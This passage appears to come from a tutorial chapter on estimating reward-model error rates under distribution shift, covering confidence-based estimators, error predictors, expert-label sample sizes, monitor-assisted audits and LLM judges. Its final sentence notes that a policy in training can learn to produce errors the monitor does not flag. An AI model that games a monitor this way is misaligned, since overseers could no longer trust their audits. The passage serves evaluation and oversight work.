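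The contents of a category can also change. "Code" may have meant short functions when the annotators labelled it and may now mean whole programs. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested an estimator that corrects only for observed differences, using two altered versions of a mathematics benchmark. The estimator overestimated language models' performance on both, and by more when the problems required different logic than when only surface details such as the numbers had changed. The paper proposes assuming a plausible strength for the unobserved factors and reporting the worst case, which gives a range instead of a precise but misleading figure.

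### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness carries over to new inputs. Garg and colleagues call their version average thresholded confidence (ATC). The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that, on held-out familiar data, the share of inputs below it equals the known error rate. The predicted error rate on new data is the share of new inputs below the same threshold. Suppose a reward model is wrong on 20% of familiar pairs, and 20% of those pairs have margins smaller than 0.4. If 30% of new pairs have margins smaller than 0.4, ATC predicts that the reward model is wrong on 30% of them, but it doesn't predict which ones.

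The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points, for image classifiers. The last column uses another label-free estimate, the rate at which two separately trained classifiers disagree.

| New images | Gap, ATC | Gap, disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, newly collected or artistic images | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Living things, familiar varieties | 4.2 | 9.9 |
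| Living things, unseen varieties | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| Objects, familiar varieties | 10.3 | 16.6 |
| Objects, unseen varieties | 18.3 | 29.6 |

Garg and colleagues found that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It was still much less accurate on unseen varieties of known classes, where a developer would most want a warning.

A simpler method adds the drop in average confidence to the known error rate. For the reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested, this method would have predicted an error rate of about 33% with translated prompts and 29% with translated summaries, but translating the summaries caused more errors than translating the prompts.

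### Error predictors trained on known mistakes

The margin reflects only the reward model's confidence. A developer with labelled pairs can instead train a separate error predictor. The reward model scores held-out pairs, the developer marks each judgement as right or wrong, and a classifier learns to predict the mark from the margin, the response lengths, the model's internal activity or other features. The pairs must be held out because a reward model makes unusually few mistakes on pairs it was trained on. At an error rate of 20%, 1,000 labelled pairs contain about 200 mistakes.

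An error predictor can detect confident errors that follow a pattern. If the reward model often goes wrong when it strongly prefers a much longer response, the predictor can learn to flag those pairs. It doesn't necessarily need access to the reward model's internals. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026) proposes a way to predict which of a language model's difficulty ratings human raters would reject. The method uses geometric measures from a much smaller model that represents sentences as points in space.

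However, the predictor is trained on mistakes from one distribution, so it is also vulnerable to distribution shift. The two-worlds argument applies to it too, because there are no labels for mistakes on inputs outside that distribution's support. The predictor may also become outdated when the developer retrains the reward model, because the new model makes different mistakes.

Most evidence on how well error predictors transfer comes from predicting errors in language models' own answers. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Its AUROC was about 0.95 on 100 mathematics problems. Classifiers trained on mathematics reached only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, while classifiers trained on ARC-Challenge itself reached 0.63 to 0.69.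 The drop therefore occurred partly because errors on ARC-Challenge are harder to detect and partly because the mathematics-trained classifiers transferred poorly.

Transfer works better when the mistakes are of the same kind. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained detectors on bare arithmetic and found that they identified calculation errors in school mathematics problems with up to 85% accuracy. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested transfer among many datasets. Most AUROCs exceeded 0.5, but on most datasets the transferred detectors added little or nothing to a simple score based on the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mainly pairs of datasets that required similar skills, such as recalling facts.

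The detector of edited responses in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* had the same weakness. It lost accuracy when a different language model did the rewording. A developer should therefore test an error predictor on a kind of input that was missing from its training, and compare it with the plain margin on that same input.

### A few expert labels

A small random sample of expert labels can answer questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. To estimate an error rate e to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

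n = 1.96² · e(1 − e) / 0.05²

labels, which is 246 if e is 20%. The worst case, an error rate of 50%, requires 385. These numbers barely depend on whether the pool contains ten thousand pairs or ten million. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points, however, quadruples the cost to about 984 labels.

Random sampling requires no assumptions about the shift or model of the errors. For this reason, *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) describes it as the natural starting point, although it may use more labels than necessary. Random sampling still requires experts who apply the right standard. If they make random mistakes on 5% of pairs, a true error rate of 20% will appear as 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23%.

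### An audit of 10,000 pairs

A monitor can make an audit more efficient, but how much it helps depends on the audit's purpose. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the reward model is wrong on 40% of the flagged pairs and 15% of the others.

| | Pairs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 1,350 | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,750 | 17.5% |

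Labelling flagged pairs finds 40 errors per 100 labels, compared with 17.5 for random pairs. But 1,350 of the 1,750 errors (77%) are in pairs the monitor did not flag, so a developer who audited only flagged pairs would miss them.

The next table compares ways to allocate 300 labels. In every row but the last, the developer estimates the overall error rate as the sample average if the sample is random, and otherwise as 0.1 times the error rate among flagged items plus 0.9 times the rate among unflagged items.

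| How the developer spends 300 labels | Flagged | Not flagged | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 30 | about 270 | 52.5 | 2.19 points |
| In proportion to group size | 30 | 270 | 52.5 | 2.15 points |
| Best split for estimation | 40 | 260 | 55 | 2.14 points |
| Half to each group | 150 | 150 | 82.5 | 2.65 points |
| Flagged pairs only | 300 | 0 | 120 | no estimate |

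The best split for estimation, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. It hardly improves on random sampling here, because this flag explains little of the variation in errors. Giving half the labels to each group looks like a sensible compromise, since it finds 57% more errors than random sampling and makes the estimate only somewhat less precise.

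The weights are needed to estimate the error rate correctly. In the half-and-half audit, 82.5 of 300 labelled pairs would be errors, a raw rate of 27.5%, which is 10 percentage points above the true rate.

### How much automatic scores can save

Stronger scores can help more. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) replayed audits on three datasets of human preferences, revealing only the labels that each method requested. They estimated how often people prefer a given response, which poses the same sampling problem as estimating how often a reward model is wrong. They sorted pairs into ten bins by a language model's score, sampled from each bin in proportion to its size, and combined the average human labels from the bins. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher, depending on the dataset and the scoring model.

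Once the bins were in place, even the best possible linear correction based on the scores reduced the squared error by only 1% to 3.5% on the preference datasets. Giving more labels to bins where the scoring model was uncertain had mixed effects. In a separate test on 19 question-answering systems, where people judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, the change in squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase.

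In the worst case, the automatic scores in one bin indicated near certainty that the evidence supported the answers, so the method cut the bin's share from 25 labels to five. But people found support for only 77% of those answers. Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling within score bins as the default, which protects an audit against overconfident scores.

Another way to reduce the number of expert labels needed is to have a language model judge the whole pool and use a few expert labels to correct its bias. Suppose the judge disagrees with the reward model on 32% of all pairs. On a random sample that experts also label, the judge disagrees with the reward model on 32% of pairs, while the experts disagree with it on 20%. Subtracting this 12-point difference from the judge's figure for the whole pool gives an estimate that experts would disagree with the reward model on 20% of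 all pairs.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much a judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed. If ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the judge's verdicts on whether the evaluated model is right, an unbiased method can make each expert label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. This factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In the paper's tests on a knowledge benchmark and a chat benchmark with binary judgements, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

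By the formula, the more accurate the judge, the fewer expert labels the developer needs. Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs and the judge's mistakes are independent of the reward model's. A judge that is also right 80% of the time reduces the 246 expert labels to about 181, and one that is right 95% of the time reduces them to about 66. The developer still needs some expert labels in both cases, because without them the developer can't know how accurate the judge is on the new inputs.

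### Which signal for which decision

Shift detectors are most useful for deciding which new kinds of input to label, since reweighting can't handle them. In the earlier example, contract clauses made up 10% of use, and their unknown error rate meant the overall rate could be anywhere between 18% and 28%. Labelling 100 randomly chosen clauses would cut the uncertainty from the clauses to about one percentage point in either direction. For this purpose, the detector doesn't have to predict errors, but it does have to flag the clauses, which may look like ordinary English.

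A developer choosing individual pairs to review should use an error predictor, such as the margin, ensemble disagreement or a trained classifier. If experts review the 1,000 flagged pairs in the audit example and correct every error, the error rate in the pool falls from 17.5% to 13.5%. Doing the same for 1,000 random pairs would reduce it only to 15.75%. As with routing to a stronger model, the benefit also depends on whether the reviewer can judge the flagged pairs correctly.

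Estimating the overall error rate requires a random sample, or a sample from every group with known weights. The developer should keep labelling some unflagged pairs even when the monitor seems to work well, because a policy in training can learn to produce errors that the monitor does not flag.
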